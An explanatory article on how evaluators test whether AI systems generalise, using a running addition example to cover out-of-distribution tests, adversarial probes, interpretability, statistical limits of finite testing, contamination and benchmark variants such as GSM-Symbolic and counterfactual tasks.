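# Testing whether an AI system generalises: out-of-distribution tests, adversarial probes and interpretability

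## What a claim of generality says, and three ways to test it

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from examples. Developers collect large amounts of text, images or solved problems, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs fit these examples. The aim is generalisation, which means succeeding on cases that were not among the examples. Evaluators usually check for it with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. But a system can score well on a benchmark because the questions resemble its training examples, and then fail when the questions change.

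The training distribution is the mix of examples that a system learned from. Inputs from the same mix are in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it in some stated way are out-of-distribution (OOD). A task family is the full set of tasks that a claim of ability covers. Generality is the ability to succeed across a wide family of tasks, including tasks unlike those in training. A claim of generality therefore covers more cases than any test can include. For example, the claim that a system "can add" covers every pair of whole numbers, but a test can include only a tiny fraction of them.

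Evaluators have three main ways to check such a claim. They can give the system OOD inputs, search for inputs on which it fails (adversarial probes), or examine the computation inside it (interpretability). Which of these will find a fault depends on how the system gets its answers, as the simple case of addition shows.

### Three adders with one score

Suppose three systems learn addition from sums of numbers with up to three digits. An evaluator gives each a thousand sums of that size, and all three score 100%.

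The stored-answers adder holds a table with an entry for each of the 1,000,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999.

The rule-of-thumb adder writes its answer from left to right, so it must choose each digit before working out the columns further right. It adds the two digits in the column, then uses only the next three columns to the right to estimate whether a carry will arrive. A column that totals 10 or more sends a carry to the left, one that totals 8 or less never does, and one that totals 9 does so only if it receives a carry. If all three columns total 9, the adder defaults to no carry. This default causes no errors with three-digit numbers, because no digit of the answer has more than three columns to its right.

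The carrying adder follows the school method. It starts at the right, writes the last digit of each column's total and carries the rest.

| Sum | Correct answer | Stored answers | Rules of thumb | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 402 | 402 | 402 | 402 |
| 12,345 + 27,154 | 39,499 | no entry | 39,499 | 39,499 |
| 12,345 + 27,655 | 40,000 | no entry | 30,000 | 40,000 |

In the last sum, the column totals from right to left are 10, 9, 9, 9 and 3. The units produce a carry that passes through the three 9s into the leading column, but they are four places from that column, just outside the rule's range. Such sums are rare, so the rule-of-thumb adder gets only about nine in ten thousand sums of random five-digit numbers wrong.

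A cruder version of the same rule appears in real language models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied older models of seven to eight billion parameters and concluded that those that write one digit at a time use only the next column to the right to predict a carry. That is enough for 147 + 293, where the tens total 13 and always carry, but not for 147 + 255, where they total 9 and carry only if the units do. The researchers tested 100 sums for each pattern of carries and found that first-digit errors were concentrated in the sets where the tens total 9. They also calculated that a one-column rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma-7B. But that calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up once in ten sums and the expected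 accuracy drops to 95%, so the pattern of errors is better evidence for the rule than the match between the averages.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Stored answers and rules of thumb are both shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on familiar data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position rather than shape.

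They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and its predictions relied largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia. A test set from the same hospitals could not have revealed this, because the token was just as useful for prediction there.

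A model can learn a shortcut even if nothing in the training data favours it. In the addition example, the carrying rule would also have scored 100%, so the score is no reason to prefer that rule to the shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this underspecification. A training pipeline (the data, model design and training procedure together) is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Incidental choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights, then determine which model it returns.

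The same problem arises without neural networks. In a standard epidemic model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does a disease with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Early case counts therefore cannot distinguish them. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak of the first disease, and under 5% at the peak of the second.

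D'Amour and colleagues' clearest experiment on neural networks used 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The evidence for underspecification is that the spread was more than twenty times wider on the pixelated images, and that a copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. The drop in the average is not evidence for it, because all the copies share that weakness.

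D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from failures in which the shortcut is the better rule on the training data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. One would expect every copy of the classifier to have the same defect, so retraining with a new seed would not help.

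The seed also affects whether models trained on addition can handle longer sums. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that, at many model sizes, independently trained models fell into two clusters, one that coped with longer sums and one that did not. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit sums in some runs, but large differences between runs that varied only the starting weights and the order of the data. One good run is therefore weak evidence about the next, though these experiments used purpose-trained models and do not settle how well the largest current systems can add.

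### Changed inputs and a changed rule

Longer sums are one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data in training and the data in use. Researchers write the distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y as a product, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either factor can change. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking them to answers does not, as when five-digit sums replace three-digit sums. In a concept shift, the rule changes while the inputs stay the same.

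*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives everyday examples of covariate shift and concept shift. Posts on two social media platforms may differ in subject and style, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either, so the difference between the platforms is a covariate shift. The same news article counts as local news for one newspaper and world news for another, which is a concept shift.

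For the adders, a change of rule could be a switch to base eight, where a column carries at 8 instead of 10. The sum 147 + 255 looks the same as before, but the right answer is now 424. All three adders still answer 402. It would be odd to count this against the carrying adder, since it had no information about the new base. A fair test with a changed rule has to state the new rule or supply examples of it, which isn't necessary when only the inputs change.

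Both definitions assume that the evaluator knows what was in the training data, but evaluators of large language models often don't. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language processing, found that most studies test covariate shifts. It also found that a growing share assume a shift without comparing the test data with the training data, and suggested that the main cause was the use of large, often unpublished training sets. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on stories with no spelling mistakes, so any typo is certain to be new to the model.

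### Intelligence or generality

An adder given base-eight problems for the first time needs an explanation or some practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposed measuring something close to how much it needs. He separates skill, or performance at a given task, from how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he uses the word "intelligence" only for that efficiency. The measure applies over a stated scope of tasks and has to account for the knowledge that developers built in, the amount of practice, and how far the test departs from that practice.

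His reason is that developers can raise a system's skill just by giving it more data. He describes a table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one. With dense enough examples, such a table can "solve" any video game for which unlimited data exist, but its ability to generalise beyond those examples never improves. Similarly, extending the simpler stored-answers adder to 100 million entries lets it add four-digit numbers perfectly, but it still cannot add five-digit numbers.

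Chollet also grades generalisation by distance. Local generalisation covers new cases from a known distribution. Broad generalisation covers situations that the designers did not foresee, within a domain such as driving. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He calls it generality when the scope is the range of human tasks. He does not think people are general in any absolute sense, since they are good at finding a short route through a set of points but poor at finding the longest one. He also does not present his definition as the "one true" account of intelligence. The paper that introduced the definition also introduced a benchmark of visual puzzles, which began the ARC-AGI series. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end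 up measuring aptitude for that class.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that AI evaluations should not try to measure intelligence. They say that researchers have no agreed definition of it and that benchmarks meant to measure it predict little about practical work. They identify three assumptions behind the idea: that systems should perform well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents ability (stability), and that a single underlying trait explains success (realism). They think only generality is needed, because fixed task sets go out of date and overlap between tasks can explain why systems that succeed at one tend to succeed at another, without assuming a single underlying trait.

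They define generality as an average. If f(t) is a system's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q is the distribution from which tasks come, then generality is the expected value of f(t) over Q. If half of Q is three-digit sums and half is random five-digit sums, the stored-answers adder scores 0.5, the rule-of-thumb adder just over 0.999 and the carrying adder 1. If Q contains only three-digit sums, all three score 1.

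An average doesn't show whether a system fails on trivial tasks or only on the hardest ones, so the authors also measure how widely its successes spread along a scale of difficulty. They count a narrower spread as more general. By this measure alone, a system that can add only one-digit numbers is more general than one that can add numbers of up to ten digits, so the measure is useful only alongside a measure of how much the system can do.

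Their empirical case is also weaker than their conceptual one. It rests partly on the finding that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, and LMArena, a benchmark of human preference. That shows the two measure different things. For example, people may prefer an answer for its tone, which ARC-AGI doesn't measure.

Which view to use depends on what an evaluator needs to know. If a buyer's tasks will all come from a known Q, the average that Dhar and colleagues propose is the right quantity, and it hardly matters whether a lookup table produced it. They say that by generality they mean breadth of performance, not generalisation in the sense of learning theory. A claim about tasks unlike those in training also requires a record of how the test tasks relate to the training data. This is the part of Chollet's argument that holds even if one rejects his definition.

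### What each kind of test observes

An OOD test observes answers to inputs that differ from the training data in a way the evaluator chose beforehand. A single four-digit sum exposes the stored-answers adder. The rule-of-thumb adder may well pass, because an evaluator who tries 500 random five-digit sums has nearly a two-in-three chance of seeing no error. Longer numbers help against this adder because they leave more places for a carry to meet three 9s in a row. With random twenty-digit numbers, it goes wrong about eight times in a thousand. An adder that looked ten columns ahead would still almost always pass, since long carries are rare in random sums, and a carry that runs the whole length of a sum becomes exponentially rarer as the sum grows. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports this difficulty and uses a test built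 by hand, with at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain.

An adversarial probe also consists of an input and an answer, but the evaluator searches for an input that makes the system fail. Someone who suspects that long carries are the weak point can try numbers with long runs of 9s and find an error in the rule-of-thumb adder within a few attempts. The same search finds no errors in the carrying adder, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that no input would cause one.

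Interpretability researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. In principle, they can tell all three adders apart on 147 + 255, where the outputs are identical, because only some of the adders compute a carry, and those that do can pass it over different distances. Researchers have done this kind of analysis for small networks. The algorithm recovered in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) handles simple carries but not cascading ones, so the fault is visible in the mechanism. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) covers models that do pass a carry through a run of 9s. The researchers confirmed this by changing activations and observing which digit of the answer changed. In both cases, they had a large advantage because they knew in advance that a correct adder must compute a carry, so they could look for it.

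## How much a finite set of tests can prove

What a test proves about untested cases depends on the task family and on whether the claim is about average success or success on every case, both of which are chosen before testing.

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out mathematically what an evaluator can infer for each kind of claim. They define a capability as a summary of a model's results over the whole task family, such as its failure rate in each setting where people will use it, or its worst failure rate on any task. Their evaluator can send the model any input and choose each one based on earlier results, but cannot look inside the model. In their version of addition, every pair of numbers is a separate task, so an adder that always fails on one pair in a million has an average failure rate of 0.0001% and a worst-case failure rate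 of 100%.

Even a claim about average accuracy can be ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark might have included. A model that gets 180 of 200 questions right has a benchmark accuracy of 90%, but the estimate of its generalised accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *New Report*, its announcement of this work, that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

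If there are few enough cases, an evaluator can prove a claim about all of them by trying each one. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) uses this idea to define the zero-error horizon, the largest size up to which a model solves every problem. One trial per problem is enough because the prompt stays fixed and the model always picks its most probable next word. Testing multiplication of two numbers from 1 to 100 takes 10,000 trials. Testing whether a model can tell if a string of up to 20 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s takes about two million. Another task is to find the fewest colours a network of points needs so that no two linked points match, and testing it would take 35 trillion trials for networks of ten labelled points alone. When there are too many cases to try, right answers on some of them can't prove a claim about all of them without further assumptions, although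 a single wrong answer still refutes it.

### What a thousand passes show

Suppose a model gets 1,000 randomly drawn sums right. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact upper limit after n tests without a failure as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. For 95% confidence, the limit is close to 3/n.

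The limit holds only if the draws are independent, and only for the distribution they come from. The rule-of-thumb adder has about a 40% chance of passing a thousand random five-digit sums. If it passed, an evaluator who put its failure rate on such sums below 0.3% would be right. But the same adder fails on every sum where a carry has to pass through three or more 9s.

The limit also holds only if the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial monitored side effects before interpreting a count of zero. Essays and computer programs are harder to grade correctly than sums. If a grader misses half of the wrong answers, a thousand apparent passes support a limit no lower than 0.6%.

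The same calculation applies to a claim that a model cannot do something, with successes in place of failures. To show that a model succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, for example, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply the calculation to safety evaluations and report that several widely cited ones ran too few trials to support the policy claims made for them. They also give a procedure that checks the results as they come in, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

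Testing several abilities at once weakens each conclusion, because every additional test is another chance to be wrong. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted chance of error equally among the tests. If a system passes all 1,000 trials for each of 20 abilities, keeping 95% confidence in all 20 conclusions together raises the upper limit on each failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

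### One sample for several environments

People may use a model in several settings, which Wu and colleagues call environments, each with its own distribution of items. The obvious way to test the model across them is to draw a separate sample from each, so the number of samples grows with the number of environments. Sometimes no method can use fewer. For example, if each environment consists of one question that appears nowhere else, and the model's answers vary between attempts, then its answers to one question carry no information about its answers to the others.

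When the environments overlap, the evaluator can draw one pooled sample and reuse it for all of them through importance weighting. An item with probability p(z) in a given environment and q(z) in the pool counts p(z)/q(z) times, so an item twice as common in that environment as in the pool counts double.

This example has four environments and four types of item. In each environment, the most common type has a probability of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each. In the pool, every type has a probability of 0.25. Dividing an environment's probabilities by the pool's gives a weight of 2.8 for the most common type and 0.4 for each of the others. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 pooled items, with the weights for two of the four environments.

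| Item type | Items drawn | Failures | Weight where A is the favourite | Weight where B is the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 50 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 250 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| C | 250 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 250 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The pooled failure rate is 7%. Where A is the favourite, the estimate is (50 × 2.8 + 20 × 0.4)/1,000, or 14.8%. Where B is the favourite, it is (5 × 2.8 + 65 × 0.4)/1,000, or 4%.

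Large weights make an estimate less precise, because a few items then determine most of it. The χ² divergence (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the weights stray from 1. It is the average of (weight − 1)² over the pool, which here is 0.25 × 1.8² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 1.08. The χ²-radius, V, is the divergence for the worst-served environment when the evaluator chooses the best possible pool. Here the equal pool is best, so V is 1.08. V would be 0 if all the environments were identical, and 3, one less than the number of environments, if they had no items in common.

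Wu and colleagues prove that a sample size proportional to (1 + V) · log(m/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate the failure rate in all m environments to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ. Sampling each environment separately takes about m · log(m/δ)/ε² items in total, so in the example a factor of 2.08 replaces a factor of 4. The reduction is far larger if a thousand environments each draw evenly from a different half of the same pool. Every weight is then 0 or 2 and the divergence is 1, so a factor of 2 replaces a factor of 1,000. The required sample size still grows with the logarithm of the number of environments, and they prove that no method can avoid this.

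The factor 1 + V is a limit on the average squared value of a weighted score. Without weights this limit is 1, so in the example it roughly doubles. The variance for a particular model can grow by more. If a model fails every item of type A and no others, items drawn directly from the environment that favours A give a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 per item. Pooled items give 0.25 × 2.8² − 0.7² = 1.47, seven times as much. For that environment, a direct sample a quarter of the size would be more precise than the pooled one. Pooling is most useful when there are many environments and they overlap heavily.

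If an environment contains items that can't be drawn from the pool, q(z) is zero for those items and the weight is undefined. The sample then provides no information about the model's performance on them. If they make up 70% of the environment, the model's overall failure rate there could lie anywhere in a range 70 percentage points wide, but if they make up 1%, the range is only one point wide.

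The χ² divergence can exaggerate the difficulty when only a small share of the environment is missing or nearly missing from the pool. If a group of items makes up 1% of the environment but one millionth of the pool, their weight is 10,000 and the divergence is about 100, even though ignoring them would shift the failure rate by at most one percentage point. Wu and colleagues also prove that the sample size must grow with the radius, but only under a condition that excludes such extreme weights. They do not know whether the result holds without that condition.

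The undefined weights are the main obstacle to claims of generality. If a test contains only three-digit sums, five-digit sums have zero probability under it, so reweighting its results cannot show how an adder handles them. The evaluator has to test longer sums or make an assumption about how the adder works.

### Failures hidden among untested inputs

Sampling cannot settle a claim about every case, even when the test covers the right distribution. Wu and colleagues prove this for a model whose inputs are the 2^n strings of n binary digits. The evaluator can make at most T queries and wants to know, to within M, how many inputs the model fails on.

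The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. Unless a query lands in the block, both models give the same results. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because an unbroken run of passes doesn't indicate where to look next.

The chance that at least one query lands in the block is at most about T(2M + 1)/2^n. If T(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2), this is no more than a quarter, so the evaluator sees only passes at least three times in four. The evaluator must then estimate the number of failures, which is either 0 or 2M + 1, and no estimate is within M of both. If the two models are equally likely, the evaluator is wrong at least half of the time in these cases, and at least three-eighths of the time overall. So no strategy can succeed with probability two-thirds against every possible model. Choosing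 queries at random doesn't change this, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies and the same limit applies to each of them.

For an adder that takes two 20-bit numbers (from 0 to 1,048,575), n is 40 and there are about 1.1 trillion possible pairs. With M = 1,000, the block contains 2,001 pairs, and 2^38 divided by 2,001 is about 137 million. So 137 million queries are not enough to determine the number of failing pairs to within 1,000.

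Assuming that the model is simple does not rule out such a fault, because the faulty adder needs only the ordinary carrying method and two comparisons, which check whether the input lies between the ends of the block. Wu and colleagues allow only Boolean circuits (networks of simple logic gates) up to a given size, and the two comparisons fit in a circuit whose size grows in proportion to n. An evaluator can therefore make far more queries than the circuit has gates and still miss the fault. Wu and colleagues state their theorem for sufficiently large n, but the counting also works at n = 40 if the evaluator cannot rule out an adder of this kind.

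These failures make up fewer than two in a billion of all inputs. If 137 million random pairs produced no failures, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that at most about 24,000 of the 1.1 trillion pairs fail. That is more than enough for most uses of an adder, but not when a single error would be disastrous or when somebody who wants the system to fail can choose the inputs.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It guarantees that any testing strategy fails on some possible model, but it does not show that trained models contain hidden blocks of failures. The rule-of-thumb adder's errors, for instance, follow a pattern that an evaluator can search for. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks, including the transformers behind current language models, but have not proved them.

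### Structure that links tested and untested inputs

Wu and colleagues note that evaluators can get around this limit if they already know something about the structure of the function the model computes. Their example is parity functions, each of which outputs 1 if the number of 1s at a fixed set of positions in a binary string is odd, and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, a few random tests are enough to check that it is the right one.

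Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one position is used by only one of them, and flipping the digit there changes that function's output but not the other's. So in every pair of inputs that differ only at this position, the functions agree on one input and disagree on the other. A wrong parity function is therefore wrong on half of all inputs, never on just a small block of them. It has a one-in-two chance of passing each random test, and about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20.

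If an evaluator knew that a system added numbers by applying the same rule to every column, and that the rule used only the two digits and the incoming carry, there would be only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations to check. Passing all 200 would prove that the system adds numbers of any length correctly.

But answers alone cannot show that a model has this structure, because an adder with a hidden block of errors would give the same answers on almost any test. The theorem assumes that nobody can inspect the model. An evaluator who can examine its mechanism may be able to show that it has the structure the argument depends on.

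### Tests the model has already seen

The 0.3% limit also depends on the test items being new to the model. Developers who train on much of the internet often cannot guarantee this, because the training data may include test items or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn without that guarantee. In his basic setting, the developer and the evaluator receive the same labelled examples. The developer can build any model from them, and the evaluator sees only the model's answers on those examples.

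Talwar proves that accurate evaluation is then possible only if a small number of inputs carry most of the probability. The proof again compares two models that look identical because both answer the known examples correctly, but one is right on all other inputs and the other is wrong on all of them. Their true failure rates differ by the probability of meeting an input outside the examples, so any estimate must be off by at least half that probability for one of the models. With 1,000 known sums out of 1.1 trillion equally likely pairs, almost all the probability lies outside the examples, and the estimate can be wrong by about 50 percentage points. The unseen failures can cover nearly all the inputs here, whereas Wu and colleagues' hidden block covered a negligible share.

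When a few inputs do dominate, contamination matters much less. Talwar's example is a transit agency's chatbot. Many users will ask it the price of a monthly pass, so its answer matters even if the question appears throughout its training data. Word use is similarly concentrated. In a 4.2-billion-word Reddit collection he cites, 1,000 distinct words make up nearly three-quarters of the text and 100,000 make up nearly 99%. A word list of moderate size could therefore test a text-to-speech system, even if its developers had seen the list.

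Known items are still less informative than new ones. The number of new items an evaluator needs does not depend on how many different inputs there are, but the number of known items needed grows roughly in proportion to how many inputs account for most of the probability. The evaluator does not have to assume how concentrated the probability is, because Talwar gives a method that estimates this from the sample and widens the limits on the failure rate when the probability is spread over many inputs.

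An evaluator can do better by querying the model on fresh inputs, even without knowing the right answers to them. Talwar's method uses a self-corrector, a procedure that works out what the answer to one input should be from the model's answers to others. For parity functions, the evaluator picks a random string r and flips the digits of the input x wherever r has a 1, which gives a third string, x′. Any parity function outputs 1 on x exactly when its outputs on r and x′ differ, so the model's answers to r and x′ imply an answer for x. The evaluator repeats this with many random strings and takes a majority vote to get a corrected answer that doesn't rely on the model's own answer to x.

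This exposes a model that has memorised the test. Suppose its direct answers to the known examples are all correct, but it computes the wrong parity function everywhere else. The corrected answers come from its behaviour on other inputs, so they follow the wrong function and are wrong for about half of the examples. To complete the estimate, the evaluator checks how often the model's direct answers differ from the corrected ones on fresh inputs.

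Wu and colleagues' approach requires knowledge of the model's structure. Talwar places no restrictions on the model but assumes that the right answers follow a rule of a known kind. His method estimates average performance and does not guarantee a correct answer in every case. It also needs a self-corrector for the task, and he describes these only for a few classes of function, such as parity functions and functions that depend on a small number of input digits. His analysis assumes a fixed input distribution, so an evaluator who wants to know how a model handles a different kind of input still has to build a test that includes such inputs.

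## Building tests that differ from the training data

Evaluators usually build a test that differs from the training data by changing tasks that a system already does well. The score on the unchanged tasks serves as a baseline, which entirely new tasks such as the ARC-AGI puzzles lack.

### How to make a fair variant

A variant is a new version of a test item, with a known correct answer. Before making variants, the evaluator states what will change and what will stay the same, such as "new names and numbers, same steps". A shift described only as "harder questions" is too vague to test, because a lower score could have several causes.

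The evaluator also needs a way to compute the answer to each variant. Suppose a question asks how many pencils each child gets if 4 children share 5 boxes of 12 pencils. A program can replace the numbers and work out the new answer, but with 7 children the pencils don't divide evenly. The program needs a rule that the total number of pencils must be divisible by the number of children.

People should check the variants too, to catch wrong answers and ambiguous wording. Their own scores also show whether a change has made the task harder. If people also do worse on the variants, a fall in the system's score isn't good evidence of a shortcut.

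The evaluator then runs each original and its variant under the same conditions and counts the pairs in which the result changes. Suppose a system gets 180 of 200 originals right and 168 of their variants, a drop of 6 percentage points. In 18 pairs the answer changed from right to wrong, in 6 it changed from wrong to right, and in the other 176 the result stayed the same. If the shift made no difference, each of the 24 changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction (the two-sided p-value) would then be about 0.023. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the evaluator has good evidence of a drop but only a rough idea of its size. Treating the originals and variants as unrelated sets would give a p-value of about 0.07, because that comparison ignores how many pairs had the same result.

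An average over variants can hide inconsistency. If a system is right on 95% of variants and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 variants of a question right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Another system with the same average might solve every variant of 95% of the questions and no variant of the rest. An evaluator can tell the two apart by also reporting the share of questions that a system solves in every variant.

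### New numbers and names

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied much of this procedure to GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and listed the values each variable could take. Software checked that the original values fitted the template and produced the original answer. The researchers read ten generated questions per template, and later reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. They generated 50 questions from each template, which gave them 50 test sets of 100 questions.

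Gemma2-9B, a small open model, scored 87% on the 100 originals and averaged 79.1% on the variants. Its scores on the best and worst test sets differed by more than 12 points, even though the sets required the same steps. GPT-4o's score barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Across the 25 models, new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. For 21 of them, the score on the originals was toward the high end of the model's scores on the variants, which the researchers suggest may be due to contamination.

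Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treated the score on the original questions as exact. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), disputes this, arguing that the original questions are also a sample. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about seven points, almost as large as Gemma2-9B's drop in score. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't accept the critics' assumptions, but concede that under those assumptions their own results are not statistically significant. The disagreement is about whether the claim concerns benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy.

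The results for individual small models also warrant some caution. The table lists identical averages and margins on the variants for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, although they score 61% and 74% on the originals.

### An irrelevant sentence

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two of the models tested subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

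Adding the extra sentence lowered accuracy far more than changing the numbers did. Compared with the variants without it, GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview from 92.7% to 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18%. Sampling error cannot explain drops of this size. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question beforehand helped a few but made little difference to most.

It is less clear how much the drops reflect poor reasoning, because some of the added sentences are ambiguous. One question asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer, $60, ignores the donations. The models o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39, and some people might do the same. Testing people on these questions would show how much of the drop comes from the wording. The added sentences followed a fixed plan,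 whereas in an adversarial probe the evaluator searches for the sentence that lowers a particular model's accuracy the most.

### Greater length and recombined parts

The researchers lengthened questions by adding clauses that affect the answer. In one example, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. Adding a further cut to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the total to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18.

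The instruction-tuned Gemma2-9B averaged 84.4% with one clause removed, 79.1% at the normal length, 68.1% with one clause added and 41.8% with two added. The o1-preview model scored between 92.7% and 95.4% at all four lengths.

Even a system that reasons correctly but makes occasional slips should score lower on longer problems. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will solve 81% of four-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones. But with a constant error rate per step, each extra step lowers the score by less than the one before, whereas Gemma2-9B's score fell by more with each added clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this acceleration as a sign of pattern matching. They also note that one clause does not always correspond to one step, and the added clauses could have been harder.

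A test of recombination puts familiar parts together in a new way. For example, a system may have trained on questions about discounts and questions about unit conversion, but never on one that needs both. The evaluator could ask for the price of three kilometres of cable, sold by the metre at 10% off. The evaluator also needs to test each part separately, since a system that can't convert kilometres to metres would fail the combined question anyway.

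### Changed rules

A test can change the rules of a task so that the same method leads to different answers. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 such tasks, which they call counterfactual. One is addition in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. The units add up to 12, which is one 9 and a remainder of 3, so the units digit is 3 and 1 carries to the next column. About a quarter of random two-digit sums have the same answer in base 9 and base 10 because no column reaches 9, so a test should leave those out.

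A model might fail such a test because it overlooked the instruction to use another base. The researchers therefore added a comprehension check, in which they asked the model for the number after a given one. In base 9, for instance, the number after 18 is 20. The table shows how accurately the March 2023 version of GPT-4 did two-digit sums when told to reason step by step, along with its score on the check.

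| GPT-4 accuracy (%) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 16 solved examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Comprehension check | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

Without solved examples, GPT-4 did much worse in base 9 than in base 10. It scored 90% on the check, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of the gap. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Familiarity therefore seems to have mattered more than similarity to base 10.

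But 16 solved examples cut the gap between base 10 and base 9 from about 60 points to under 12. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off. Even so, the first row measures how GPT-4 did without practice, and the second shows that it could learn much of the task from a few examples. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the number of examples needed would be part of the result.

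The other tasks also produced gaps. The researchers invented a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of programs in ordinary Python and 24.8% in the altered version. When the researchers swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

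Equal difficulty is hard to guarantee. Answers in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than answers in base 10, and base 11 requires an extra digit symbol. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. These differences seem too small to explain a 60-point gap, but they could matter if the gap were only a few points.

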